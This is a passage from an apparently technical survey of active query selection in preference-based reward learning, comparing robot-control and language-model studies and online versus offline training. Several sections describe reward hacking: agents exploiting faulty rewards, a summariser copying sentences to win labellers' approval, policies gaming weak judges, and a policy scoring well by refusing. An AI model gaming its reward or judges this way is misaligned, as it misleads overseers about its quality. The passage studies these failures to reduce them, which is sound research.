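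The population had its clearest advantage when the teacher answered at random on pairs of clips whose returns were within a set percentage of each other. With a perfect teacher, the population and QPA performed about equally on the larger locomotion tasks. With a 10% threshold for random answers, the population earned about 750 on Walker walk, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE, over ten runs. Sampling only from recent behaviour produces many pairs of similar clips, so this kind of noise harms it most. QPA's good result with the Mistake teacher is consistent with this, because that teacher errs equally often on easy and difficult pairs.

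*PB²* also tests a version that keeps the population of agents but removes the bonus and gives each agent its own reward model from an ensemble. If the ensemble captured what was still unknown about the reward, the agents should have behaved differently from one another. Instead, they performed much like QPA, and in the navigation task the reward models looked very similar. This agreement supports the earlier concern, which matters for every disagreement rule, that a small ensemble can miss uncertainty that a person would consider obvious.

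### Asking what would settle the choice of policy

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues chose a different target in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and identifies several policies that could still be the best one. It then asks the question expected to reveal most about the difference between those policies' returns. Using the visitation distributions μ of two policies, A and B, that difference is

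return of A − return of B = sum over s, a of (μ_A(s, a) − μ_B(s, a)) × R(s, a)

A state that both policies visit equally often drops out of the sum, however uncertain its reward is.

Suppose a delivery robot has two possible routes. Both spend 80% of the time in the same corridor, and the rest on a lawn (route A) or in a car park (route B). The standard deviations of the estimated rewards are 5 for the corridor, 1 for the lawn and 2 for the car park. An uncertainty rule would ask about the corridor, and so would a rule that multiplies uncertainty by current visitation. But the answer wouldn't help to choose a route. If the estimates are independent, the standard deviation of the difference in return is

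0.2 × √(1² + 2²) = 0.45

Learning the corridor's exact reward leaves it at 0.45, while learning the car park's reduces it to 0.2. Asking about the car park is therefore more useful, even if the robot has never taken route B.

This rule comes closer than the others to the value of information, the ideal described earlier. It also resembles optimised-policy sampling. If one candidate policy exploits an overrated behaviour and another doesn't, the two differ on that behaviour, so it is a good behaviour to query. The method still needs some uncertainty about the behaviour's reward, so it apparently has no basis for a query if every plausible reward function overrates the behaviour equally.

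Feng and colleagues call the approach promising but computationally demanding, and chose likelihood under the current policy because it is easy to calculate. The approach is demanding because finding each candidate policy may require its own training run. This may be acceptable for a small robot network, but for a large language model it would multiply the most computationally intensive part of training.

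### Better uncertainty estimates without policy drift

If weak ensembles limit disagreement rules, better uncertainty estimates should help. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested this with a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Because the agent's learning could not change the candidate queries, the experiment separates the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the effects of drift.

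PreferenceEKF avoids training several networks. It first trains one reward model on eight labels and records how the weights change. It uses these changes to find 200 directions in which the weights can vary, then maintains a probability distribution over positions along those directions. After each label, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a technique commonly used to track a moving object from noisy measurements. It can then draw 100 plausible reward models with little computation and calculate the information gain of each candidate query.

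Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four alternatives on 12 tasks, with 12 runs per task and 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences better than an ensemble of five reward models and trained roughly five times faster. But choosing its queries by information gain was only slightly better than choosing them at random, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Choosing them by disagreement or entropy did not beat random selection either. The ensemble did benefit significantly from active selection.

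A method with better uncertainty estimates can gain less from choosing its queries than one with worse estimates, possibly because it learns so much from random labels that there is less room for improvement. This weakens the idea that poor estimates are the main reason for the small gains, at least on these tasks. In a test with labels from many human annotators, active selection did not beat random selection for any of the five methods. The team attributes this to differences between the annotators, which none of the methods could represent.

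Zhou and Biyik then trained policies on the learned rewards. Although the reward models differed clearly in accuracy, the resulting policies performed about equally well, at or slightly below the level of policies trained on the true reward. This is partly because the training algorithm learned from recorded trajectories without acting in the environment. The reward can have little effect on what such algorithms learn when the recordings already show expert behaviour. A policy that stays near the recordings is also unlikely to find a flaw in the reward model. Zhou and Biyik leave to future work whether their uncertainty estimates could reduce reward hacking.

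### Reward hacking that the scores can hide

All these comparisons rank methods by true return or success rate, or by how well the reward model predicts preferences. Only Lee and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true reward along the path of a trained policy. They did this for all four tasks and found the two reasonably well aligned. The agents in those plots learned from an oracle teacher, and the plots did not compare query rules. The reward models also scored every step between −1 and 1, which limits how much an agent can gain from one badly overrated action.

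The scripted reward can also be faulty. In the Cheetah task, for example, it depends only on forward speed. Hu and colleagues noticed that the scripted teacher preferred a clip of the robot lying down while still sliding forward to one of it standing still, though people would normally choose the opposite. Agents trained on the scripted teacher's answers moved aggressively and sometimes rolled over, while those trained on 100 answers from the researchers ran more naturally. A benchmark that treats the scripted reward as the truth would give the rolling robot a high score for exploiting a faulty reward.

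That experiment also tested QPA on a small scale with human labels. Two people labelled the pairs and could skip difficult ones, and QPA learned faster than PEBBLE. This result and DUO's test with a single user are most of the evidence from human labels that these query rules help a robot learn, and that evidence covers only the speed of learning.

Measuring hacking in these benchmarks would require little extra work. The simulator already provides the true return and the reward model the predicted one, so researchers could plot both for every query rule without collecting more labels. They would also need to keep training the agent well after labelling stops, because a rule that leaves loopholes in the reward model may seem to work until the policy finds them.

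## Language-model experiments that select queries by uncertainty

Candidates are easier to generate when the policy is a language model instead of a robot, because a chatbot can write many answers to one prompt without acting in an environment. But uncertainty is harder to estimate, because developers usually build every member of an ensemble from the same pretrained model. Published results range from a tenfold reduction in the number of labels needed to no reduction.

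### An early test that found no gain

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Their main reward models had 417 million parameters. At each step, a program drew 16 comparisons at random from a training set of 92,858 and revealed the human answer to one of them, until it had 4,096 labels. The researchers compared four ways of picking that one:

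- at random
- the comparison with a predicted preference closest to 50%
- the comparison with the largest variance across the ensemble
- Thompson sampling, which draws one ensemble member at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward

Over five training runs, none of the other rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

The entropy rule, which picks pairs with predictions near 50%, may have failed because it favours noisy pairs. Selecting by ensemble variance should avoid such pairs, so Gleave and Irving checked whether variance tracks the model's actual error. They trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, so they knew exactly how noisy each label was. Then they trained ensembles on labels sampled from this oracle and compared each ensemble's variance with its error. The rank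 correlation was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36, with 42 members, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error.

They suspect that the ensemble members were too alike. Each was a copy of one pretrained network with a new random final layer, fine-tuned on a different resample of the labels. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the network stays close to its pretrained state, but for the same reason the members probably make the same mistakes, which would make their disagreement uninformative. One remedy would be to pretrain several separate language models, which is expensive.

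Gleave and Irving warn that a fixed pool may understate the benefit of choosing queries, because newly written summaries could make more informative pairs than any in the dataset. The test also had little room to show a benefit, because a model of the same size trained on the full training set agreed with labellers on only about 62% of test comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

### Epistemic networks and double Thompson sampling

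In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) changed both the uncertainty estimate and the supply of candidates, and got a very different result. They froze Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and fed its internal representation of each response into ten small networks. Each network started from different random weights, and training penalised it for moving far from them. The networks' predictions therefore had to agree where there were labels, but could keep their initial differences elsewhere. They call this an epistemic neural network. Drawing one of the ten at random amounts to drawing one plausible reward function.

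For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses. Double Thompson sampling then picked two of them:

1. Draw a network at random and take the response that it scores highest.
2. Draw a network again and take its highest-scoring response.
3. If both draws give the same response, repeat the second step up to 30 times, then fall back on a random choice.

The labeller therefore compares two responses that each have some chance of being the best. The team compared this rule with three others. Passive sampling picked two responses at random. Boltzmann sampling favoured responses with high predicted reward, using a single reward model with no uncertainty estimate. Infomax picked the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference, which is the disagreement rule from the robot experiments.

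A simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preference data, gave noisy answers to the queries. In the final test, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to a new prompt, the learned reward model picked one, and the rater gave the probability that it would beat an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many queries to reach the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax did well early but later fell far behind. The team attributes this to infomax continuing to refine its estimates for responses that earlier labels have already shown to be poor.

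All the candidates came from a fixed model, but picking the best of 100 is a form of optimisation. Double Thompson sampling selects for labelling the responses that score highest under plausible reward models, and the final test uses the responses that score highest under the learned reward model. Part of the tenfold saving may therefore come from labelling behaviour close to what the optimised system produces. Boltzmann sampling also does this, so double Thompson sampling's large lead over Boltzmann is better evidence that using uncertainty helps than its lead over passive sampling.

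### The same approach with a changing policy

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also trained the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the rater. For each prompt, the current policy wrote 16 responses, and the program sent the rater the pair with the largest variance across 100 small networks. After every 64 answers from the rater, the program updated both the policy and the reward model it was training.

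With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The team also ran the online method with a pair picked at random from the 16 responses, which separates the benefit of fresh responses from the benefit of choosing among them. Random pairs from the current policy did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by variance did better still.

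The paper's headline 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. It assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used.

Choosing by variance is the infomax rule that had fallen behind in 2024. It may have recovered because the current policy stops writing responses that earlier labels have shown to be poor, so the rule can no longer waste queries on them. This would fit Feng and colleagues' finding in robot control that uncertainty works best among clips that are already relevant to the policy. But the team didn't test double Thompson sampling in the new setting, and the uncertainty estimate and the number of candidates had also changed.

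Selecting high-variance pairs also has a simpler benefit: it helps avoid near-duplicate responses. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would add almost no information. Random selection will sometimes pick such pairs, especially when the prompt calls for a short answer.

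Because the simulated rater both supplied the labels and scored the policy, the win rate measures true reward in this artificial setting, but it is still little evidence about reward hacking. For offline training, the team kept whichever version of the policy had the highest win rate on a set of test prompts, which would hide a later decline. They also found that earlier online methods collapsed after enough training, and they prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. Both of their online methods used the constant, so it can't explain the difference between random pairs and high-variance pairs, but it may explain some of the lead over offline training.

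### Choosing uncertain pairs or unequal pairs

Double Thompson sampling did badly in the broadest comparison of selection rules so far. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models and had a large language model judge the chosen pairs. They used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO, which they scored by its average on four benchmarks, and separately to train a reward model, which they scored by its accuracy on RewardBench 2. The responses came from a fixed pool, and the policy being trained generated none of them on demand.

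| Rule | Pair it selects | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | Most uncertain preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson | Two likely winners | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson | A likely winner and a likely loser | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest gap on an optimistic estimate | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst after judging all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
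| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion-parameter model's answer and a 0.6-billion one's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Gains are relative to the untrained starting model. Based on repeated runs, the team judged differences of at least 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model to be significant. By that standard, infomax matched random choice on the reward model but did worse on the policy, and double Thompson sampling did worse on both. The two new rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, beat random choice on both measures. The policy did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 random pairs.

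Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling finds good responses, as intended, but pairs them with each other. DPO learns by making one response more likely and the other less likely, so it learns little from a pair of equally strong responses. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, the reward model had to pick the best of 100 responses, so it needed to tell strong responses apart.

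Uncertainty probably contributed little to the policy's gains. DeltaQwen produced the best policy without an uncertainty estimate or a judge, by assuming that the larger model's answer is better. MaxMin also ignores uncertainty and came close to the new rules, but it requires judging all 30 responses. The new rules find pairs of responses that differ in quality while judging only two responses per prompt, and they also work for reward models, where DeltaQwen did badly.

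The ranking also depends on the training algorithm. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random choice and double Thompson sampling did remarkably well once the datasets were large. A preference for unequal pairs could also be a weakness under heavy optimisation, when the reward model mostly has to compare responses that all score highly, but the benchmarks in this study don't test that.

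Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make nearly the opposite choice and look for close calls. For each pair, they calculate

width of the uncertainty − size of the estimated score gap

and query the pair with the highest result. Suppose the reward model estimates one gap as 3, give or take 2, and another as 0.3, give or take 0.8. A rule that considers only width would query the first pair. Zhao and Jun's rule gives it 2 − 3 = −1 and gives the second pair 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The first estimate is vague, but the whole range is above zero, so the winner is already clear.

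They prove that this can save many labels. In an idealised case with 100 unrelated pairs, one of which has a true gap of only 0.1, a rule that considers only width needs on the order of 10,000 labels, while their rule needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

They then tested the rule on a fixed set of human preferences about chatbot responses. The reward model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and the program chose 50 pairs at a time. Over 50 runs, their rule consistently produced more accurate reward models than random choice and four other rules, including one based only on width and one based only on closeness to a tie. These reward models also picked better responses from sets of eight, according to two other reward models, but some of the differences were within the margin of error.

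This rule selects queries to help the reward model rank every pair correctly, but ranking accuracy doesn't quite match policy quality. Misranking two nearly equal responses barely harms the policy. Overestimating a gap in reward can harm it a lot, even when the ranking is right, because the exponential tilt depends on the size of the gap. The rule stops selecting a pair once there is little uncertainty about which response is better.

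### How the starting model affects the estimates

If poor uncertainty estimates explain the early failure, a better starting model or estimation method might fix it. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods: an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model, an ensemble of lightweight adapters that adjust the whole model, random dropout of connections, and a Bayesian linear layer. Each method gives a range for every response's score. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' ranges don't overlap, and the evaluation rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

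No method was best throughout. The size of the starting model and its earlier training mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. They did worse than the adapters and dropout when they started from a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

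Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so their uncertainty estimates were probably worse than necessary. But the specialised starting models had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs. A developer who uses one relies on those labels, and every member of the ensemble will share any bias in them. *RewardUQ* also doesn't test separately pretrained models, the remedy that Gleave and Irving proposed, or examine whether better estimates lead to better queries or less reward hacking.

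### A null result with the current policy

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found little sign that selecting queries works better on fresh responses in online DPO, although Gleave and Irving's warning about fixed pools suggests it should. They trained four language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on responses from the current policy. Their selection rule first took the prompts with the most varied responses, then the response pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward.

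The rule did not consistently achieve a higher win rate than choosing pairs at random, whether the judge was a small reward model or one of the GPT-5 models. It also made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. The team suggests that the current policy's responses are already so relevant and varied that a random pair is good enough.

Oh and colleagues also measured general ability on seven standard benchmarks and found a failure that the win rates did not show. With the weakest judge, DeBERTa, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10 points. Random selection did not prevent this, and the active rule did not do so reliably. Gemma-2B was an exception on a harmlessness task with the DeBERTa judge, where it lost 12.4 points on average with random pairs but only 0.4 with the active rule. The standard deviation with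 random pairs was 14 points because some runs collapsed and others didn't, so the active rule may have prevented occasional collapses without improving a typical run.

This experiment only partly tests selection by uncertainty. The rule selects uncertain prompts, but within each prompt it picks the pair of responses whose implicit rewards under the policy differ most. It also doesn't measure disagreement among reward models, so the result doesn't contradict the gain Asghari and colleagues found from high-variance pairs.

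### Sending uncertain outputs to a stronger judge

An uncertainty test can also run during policy training, where it selects queries from the current policy's own responses. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) paired a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before giving a verdict. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses and the reward model compared every pair. Any pair above an uncertainty threshold went to DeepSeek-R1, whose verdict replaced the reward model's prediction in the policy update.

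Xu and colleagues' reward model scores pairs directly, which avoids a problem that affects every ensemble of ordinary reward models. Only the gaps between an ordinary reward model's scores matter, so two models can give very different scores while agreeing on every comparison, and the spread in their scores can look like uncertainty even when the models agree. Xu and colleagues estimate uncertainty from how far a pair lies from the training pairs in the network's internal representation, so their measure is partly a measure of novelty.

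On RewardBench, a fixed set of test comparisons, the reward model alone was 87.3% accurate and DeepSeek-R1 alone was 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised the reward model's accuracy to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% when the same number were sent at random, so the uncertainty estimate identified many of the reward model's mistakes.

The effect on the trained policy was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons without the judge and 29.8% when uncertainty routing sent about 18% of pairs to the judge. Sending a similar share at random gave 28.5%. At a stricter threshold, random routing gave only 26.5%. There is no obvious reason why occasional help from a better judge would make the policy worse than having no judge, so differences of one or two points may be mostly noise.

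Routing has an advantage over labelling rounds because the correction takes effect in the same update. In the Atari experiments, an agent could exploit a loophole for hours before anyone labelled it. But Xu and colleagues don't add the judge's verdicts to the reward model's training data, so the judge has to correct the same error each time it recurs. They describe retraining on these verdicts as a natural extension, and suggest that people could label the most uncertain pairs. A response that the reward model confidently overrates would still go unchecked.

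### Why the results conflict

| Study | Source of candidate responses | What the researchers measured | Compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Fixed pool | Reward-model accuracy | No gain |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Fixed model, 100 per prompt | Simulated win rate, best of 100 | About a tenth of the labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Current policy, 16 per prompt | Simulated win rate during training | Higher win rate |
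| Melikidze and colleagues | Fixed pool from 30 models | Benchmarks and reward-model accuracy | Gain only for rules that seek unequal pairs |
| Zhao and Jun | Fixed pool | Accuracy and best of eight | Modest gain |
| Oh and colleagues | Current policy | Win rate and benchmarks | No consistent gain |
| Xu and colleagues | Fixed test pairs, then current policy | Accuracy, then benchmarks | Clear gain in accuracy, small gain for the policy |

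The source of the responses can't explain the pattern alone, since selecting by uncertainty has both succeeded and failed with fixed pools and with current policies. The number of comparisons to choose from probably matters. Gleave and Irving's program chose one of 16 comparisons each time, while 100 responses to a prompt offer 4,950 possible pairs. But having many pairs isn't enough, since infomax had 435 per prompt in *ActiveUltraFeedback* and still didn't beat random choice.

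How the labels are used explains more of the difference in results. Comparing responses that are likely to be the best helps a reward model that has to pick the best of many much more than it helps DPO. *ActiveDPO* (2025) argues that a developer should define uncertainty using the language model being trained, because reinforcement learning may not turn a better separate reward model into a better policy. The small policy gains from routing fit that argument. However, Asghari and colleagues found that methods without a separate reward model weren't competitive with their own.

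The kind of labeller may also matter. Both tenfold savings come from experiments in which a reward model supplied the labels. A reward model applies one fixed scoring function to every response, and that function may be easier for a closely related language model to learn than the preferences of many different people. Of the two studies that used human labels, Gleave and Irving found no gain and Zhao and Jun found a modest one. In robot control, Zhou and Biyik also found no benefit from active selection when the labels came from many human annotators. None of these studies has reproduced the tenfold saving with new human labels.

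Unlike experiments that use ensembles as penalties, none of these studies plots predicted reward against true reward as a policy trains for longer. The studies give some reason to choose uncertain pairs from the current policy when labels are scarce, but they don't show whether the resulting reward model will stay accurate under further optimisation.

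## Comparisons of online and offline training of language models

A developer can collect every label before training a language model, or keep collecting them as the model's behaviour changes. Comparing the two should show how much it helps to label current behaviour. But many experiments that compare "online" with "offline" training use no new labels, so they don't measure this benefit.

### Early tests with new human labels

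Ziegler and colleagues tried both offline and online training in 2019 with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the offline runs, people chose the best of four outputs from the starting model. In the online runs, labelling continued while the policy trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Some of the online queries showed two outputs from the current policy and two from the starting model. The team used these queries to track progress and also added them to the training data, so the online data included some outputs from the starting model.

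On two style tasks, continuing a passage in a happy or a vividly descriptive way, 5,000 labels collected online worked about as well as 5,000 collected offline. Human judges split 50–50 on the first task and 52–48 in favour of online labels on the second. These tasks were easy to learn, since 20,000 labels gave about the same performance as 5,000.

On summarization, a harder task, judges preferred the online model's summary over the offline model's for 64% of Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles when both models were trained with 60,000 labels. However, the online Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, so chance differences between training runs may be nearly as large as the online advantage. The team also fixed the weight of the KL penalty for summaries, not the final KL distance, so the online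 and offline policies may have moved different distances from the starting model.

New labels didn't stop the online summariser from exploiting its labellers. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. The researchers failed to catch this partly because online collection needed fast answers, which left little time for quality control. They recommended alternating between labelling a batch of outputs and training the policy against a frozen reward model, with each new batch taken from the latest policy.

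In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic updated their reward model and policy roughly every week. Their reward models had become less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of labelled examples of very good responses. In each round, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and policy. These comparisons are optimised-policy queries, because each policy had already been trained against the latest reward model. Training also made the responses less varied, so the team collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

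Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models had about 20% more data and better training settings than the earlier ones. The team therefore ran a controlled test with 52-billion-parameter models. One run used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from early models. The other used the same number, split equally among responses from those early models, responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and responses from the weekly rounds' policies. Everything else was identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

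This is the best early evidence that the choice of which behaviour to label matters for a language model, because the comparison used human labels and held their number fixed. But it was a single pair of runs and can't separate the effect of the weekly policies from that of the best-of-several responses. It also didn't test new labels without the old ones.

Weekly rounds did not make the reward model fully reliable either. Crowdworkers' ratings of the online models improved during training, but did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to the change in the policy's outputs. The final reward model was also least accurate on its newest data, at 67% on comparisons from the weekly policies and 74% on those from the early models.

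Their data on harmful requests contained little guidance, after the first turn, on what a thoughtful reply would look like, and more rounds would not have fixed this. Crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, so the conversations got steadily worse. A policy could score very well just by refusing. The team planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

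Meta followed a similar routine for its Llama 2 chat models. The model card in *Llama 2* (2023) lists over a million new human-annotated examples. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta and Anthropic both typically collected new comparisons each week from people using the latest models. Meta also kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in its reward data throughout, so the data covered older behaviour as well as the latest policy's. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits both projects with significant gains but notes that outsiders don't have full access to the data and training details. Llama 2 is therefore evidence of what a major developer thought worth paying for, but it was not a controlled test of how to allocate a fixed number of labels.

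### What "online" can mean

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "online" for training that can collect more preferences from the labeller. Other papers use the word for training that generates new responses and scores them with a fixed reward model. The term can therefore refer to new responses, new labels or new scores, and a study may change one of these without the others.

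Researchers choose a query only when they collect new labels. Scoring more text with a fixed reward model applies what the model has already learned, but adds no information about what people want. Ziegler and colleagues trained even their offline policies on new responses with new scores. Their online and offline runs differed in which outputs people had labelled, so comparing them is relevant to the choice of query, as is the controlled test by Bai and colleagues.

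### Why new responses help even without new labels

The most detailed comparison of online and offline training, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), used the same labels for both methods but different responses and scores. It relabelled four public preference datasets with an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model in place of people. The offline policy trained directly on these labelled pairs. The online policy trained on its own fresh responses, judged by a smaller preference model that had been trained on the same pairs. Both policies used the same loss function, IPO, which widens the gap in probability between the winning and losing responses up to a set target.

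A policy can often win more comparisons by moving further from where it started, so the team compared policies at equal KL distances from the starting model. On all four datasets, the golden model's preference for each policy rose with distance and then fell, which is consistent with overoptimisation. Online policies generally did better at the same distance and reached a higher peak. Their lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for general chat and harmlessness. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain this lead, because the offline results came from many combinations of settings and the online results from only one.

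Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the gap:

| Proposed reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of responses | Train offline on all the online run's data, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on general chat |
| The offline responses are poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| The preference model judges pairs better than an offline policy does | Compare judging accuracy with win rate | It does, but accuracy did not predict win rate |
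| The loss compares winners with losers | Train only on winning responses | Gap remained, except on general chat |
| The policy is too small | Increase it from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most revealing because it changed only the order of the data. Without shuffling, offline training on the saved data would repeat the online run exactly. A little shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling made performance much worse. The timing of the data therefore matters as well as its coverage, because a policy learns best from responses close to those it currently produces.

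Coverage explained more of the gap in other settings. When the policy trained only on winning responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Larger policies also made better use of the shuffled data on two of three tasks. The coverage explanation therefore partly held up, while none of the other explanations could account for the gap alone. Coverage theory, discussed earlier, offers a related reason for the online advantage.

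A final set of tests varied which responses the golden model labelled. The offline policy learned poorly when both responses in a pair came from the online policy after 4,000 training steps, or when one came from step 800 and the other from step 4,000. It did better when at least one came from the starting policy. The later responses were better in absolute terms, but too far from what the offline policy could produce at the start of its training.

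This result doesn't show whether the same labels on an optimised policy's outputs would have improved a reward model, because the offline policy learned directly from the labelled pairs. Bai and colleagues used their labels to train a reward model. Another measurement by Tang and colleagues supports collecting new labels. The preference model became less and less accurate at judging the online policy's responses as the policy changed, which they say may partly explain the overoptimisation. Fresh responses kept the training relevant to the policy but didn't correct the preference model that scored them.

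### When the age of a response matters

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) also kept the reward model fixed and tested when training on recent responses helps. They varied how many responses the policy generated before each round of updates. With 64 responses, every update used fresh ones, while with 256, the last updates in each round used responses from a policy several steps out of date.

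They trained language models on artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length. When shorter was always better, the starting model rarely wrote the best responses, and fresher data led to faster learning and a higher true reward. When the ideal was the average length in the dataset, which the starting model already produced often, fresher data made little difference. Fresher data helped most when they also skewed the preference data towards short responses, so that the labelled examples no longer resembled the starting model's output.

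Fresh responses also helped in a more realistic test, in which a 1.4-billion-parameter model followed general instructions. The team argues that such tasks usually resemble the first case, because people prefer much longer responses than the starting model tends to write.

Training on each response more than once was less harmful than training on old ones. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, probably because it limits the influence of responses that no longer match the policy. A simpler method, which trains on the best of several responses, improved with two updates per batch but got worse with too many.

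The condition that Tajwar and colleagues identified probably applies to labels too. If the starting model rarely produces the best responses, few of them will be labelled, and the reward model will have to extrapolate to score them. Their experiments don't test this, because they never update the reward model after training begins.

### PILAF and the pairs that current-policy sampling underweights

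Drawing both responses in a query from the current policy may not be the best use of a label. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) derived a different rule for choosing them by comparing DPO with training on the true reward.

Take a pair of responses with a true reward gap of D and a gap of d in DPO's implicit reward, τ × log(π(y)/π₀(y)). An update that followed the true objective would depend on the error in the gap, D − d. DPO learns from wins and losses, so its update depends on the error in the predicted win probability. When the error is small, this is roughly

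(D − d) / (2 + eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ)

The divisor is 4 when the policy predicts a tie and about 22 when it predicts a gap of 3 points. An error of the same size therefore has about 5.5 times less influence on the pair with the 3-point gap.

PILAF makes up for this by sending the labeller more lopsided pairs. It defines two variants of the current policy π, with π₀ as the starting policy:

π₊(y) ∝ π(y) × (π(y)/π₀(y))^τ

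π₋(y) ∝ π(y) × (π₀(y)/π(y))^τ

In the exact version of the method, some queries contain two responses from π and the rest contain one from each variant, in shares that depend on the prompt. A pair's chance of selection then grows in proportion to 2 + eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ. This cancels the divisor, so DPO's updates point, to a first approximation, in the same direction as updates on the true objective. The practical version uses half of each query type and applies the formulas one token at a time. Generating the responses takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, but each query still needs only one human comparison.

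The name stands for "policy-interpolated learning", though only π₋ lies between the current and starting policies. π₊ lies slightly beyond the current policy, in the direction training has moved it. With τ = 0.1, as in the experiments, the current policy is the starting policy tilted by its own implicit reward at β = 10, and π₋ and π₊ correspond to β = 9 and β = 11.

That makes PILAF a mild form of optimised-policy sampling, probably too mild to find a reward hack much sooner. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses are flawed, and the policy's implicit reward for these is 1 point higher than for the rest. About 2% of ordinary queries would then compare a flawed response with a sound one, compared with about 3% of queries that use the two variants.

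The team tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A reward model of the same size supplied the labels and the final scores. In one experiment, the policy trained in large batches, and the comparison covered the second batch. In the other, the policy received new labels at every training step.

| Source of the two responses | Batches: true reward | Batches: KL | Every step: true reward | Every step: KL |
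|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| One current, one starting | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

In the batch experiment, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards about halfway through, saving roughly 40% of the training time. When labels arrived at every step, PILAF's final reward was almost the same as ordinary current-policy sampling's, but the policy stayed closer to its starting point. Picking the best and worst of eight responses gave a similar trade-off between reward and distance from the starting point, but finished with a lower reward. The tables omit the variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

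Another test started from a policy that had overfitted to old data. With ordinary sampling, the policy moved rapidly away from the starting model while its true reward improved less and less. With PILAF, training was unstable at first, but the policy ended with a higher reward and a much smaller KL distance from the starting model. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't plot the policy's implicit reward alongside the true one, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from less reward hacking.

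### How much the sampler adds

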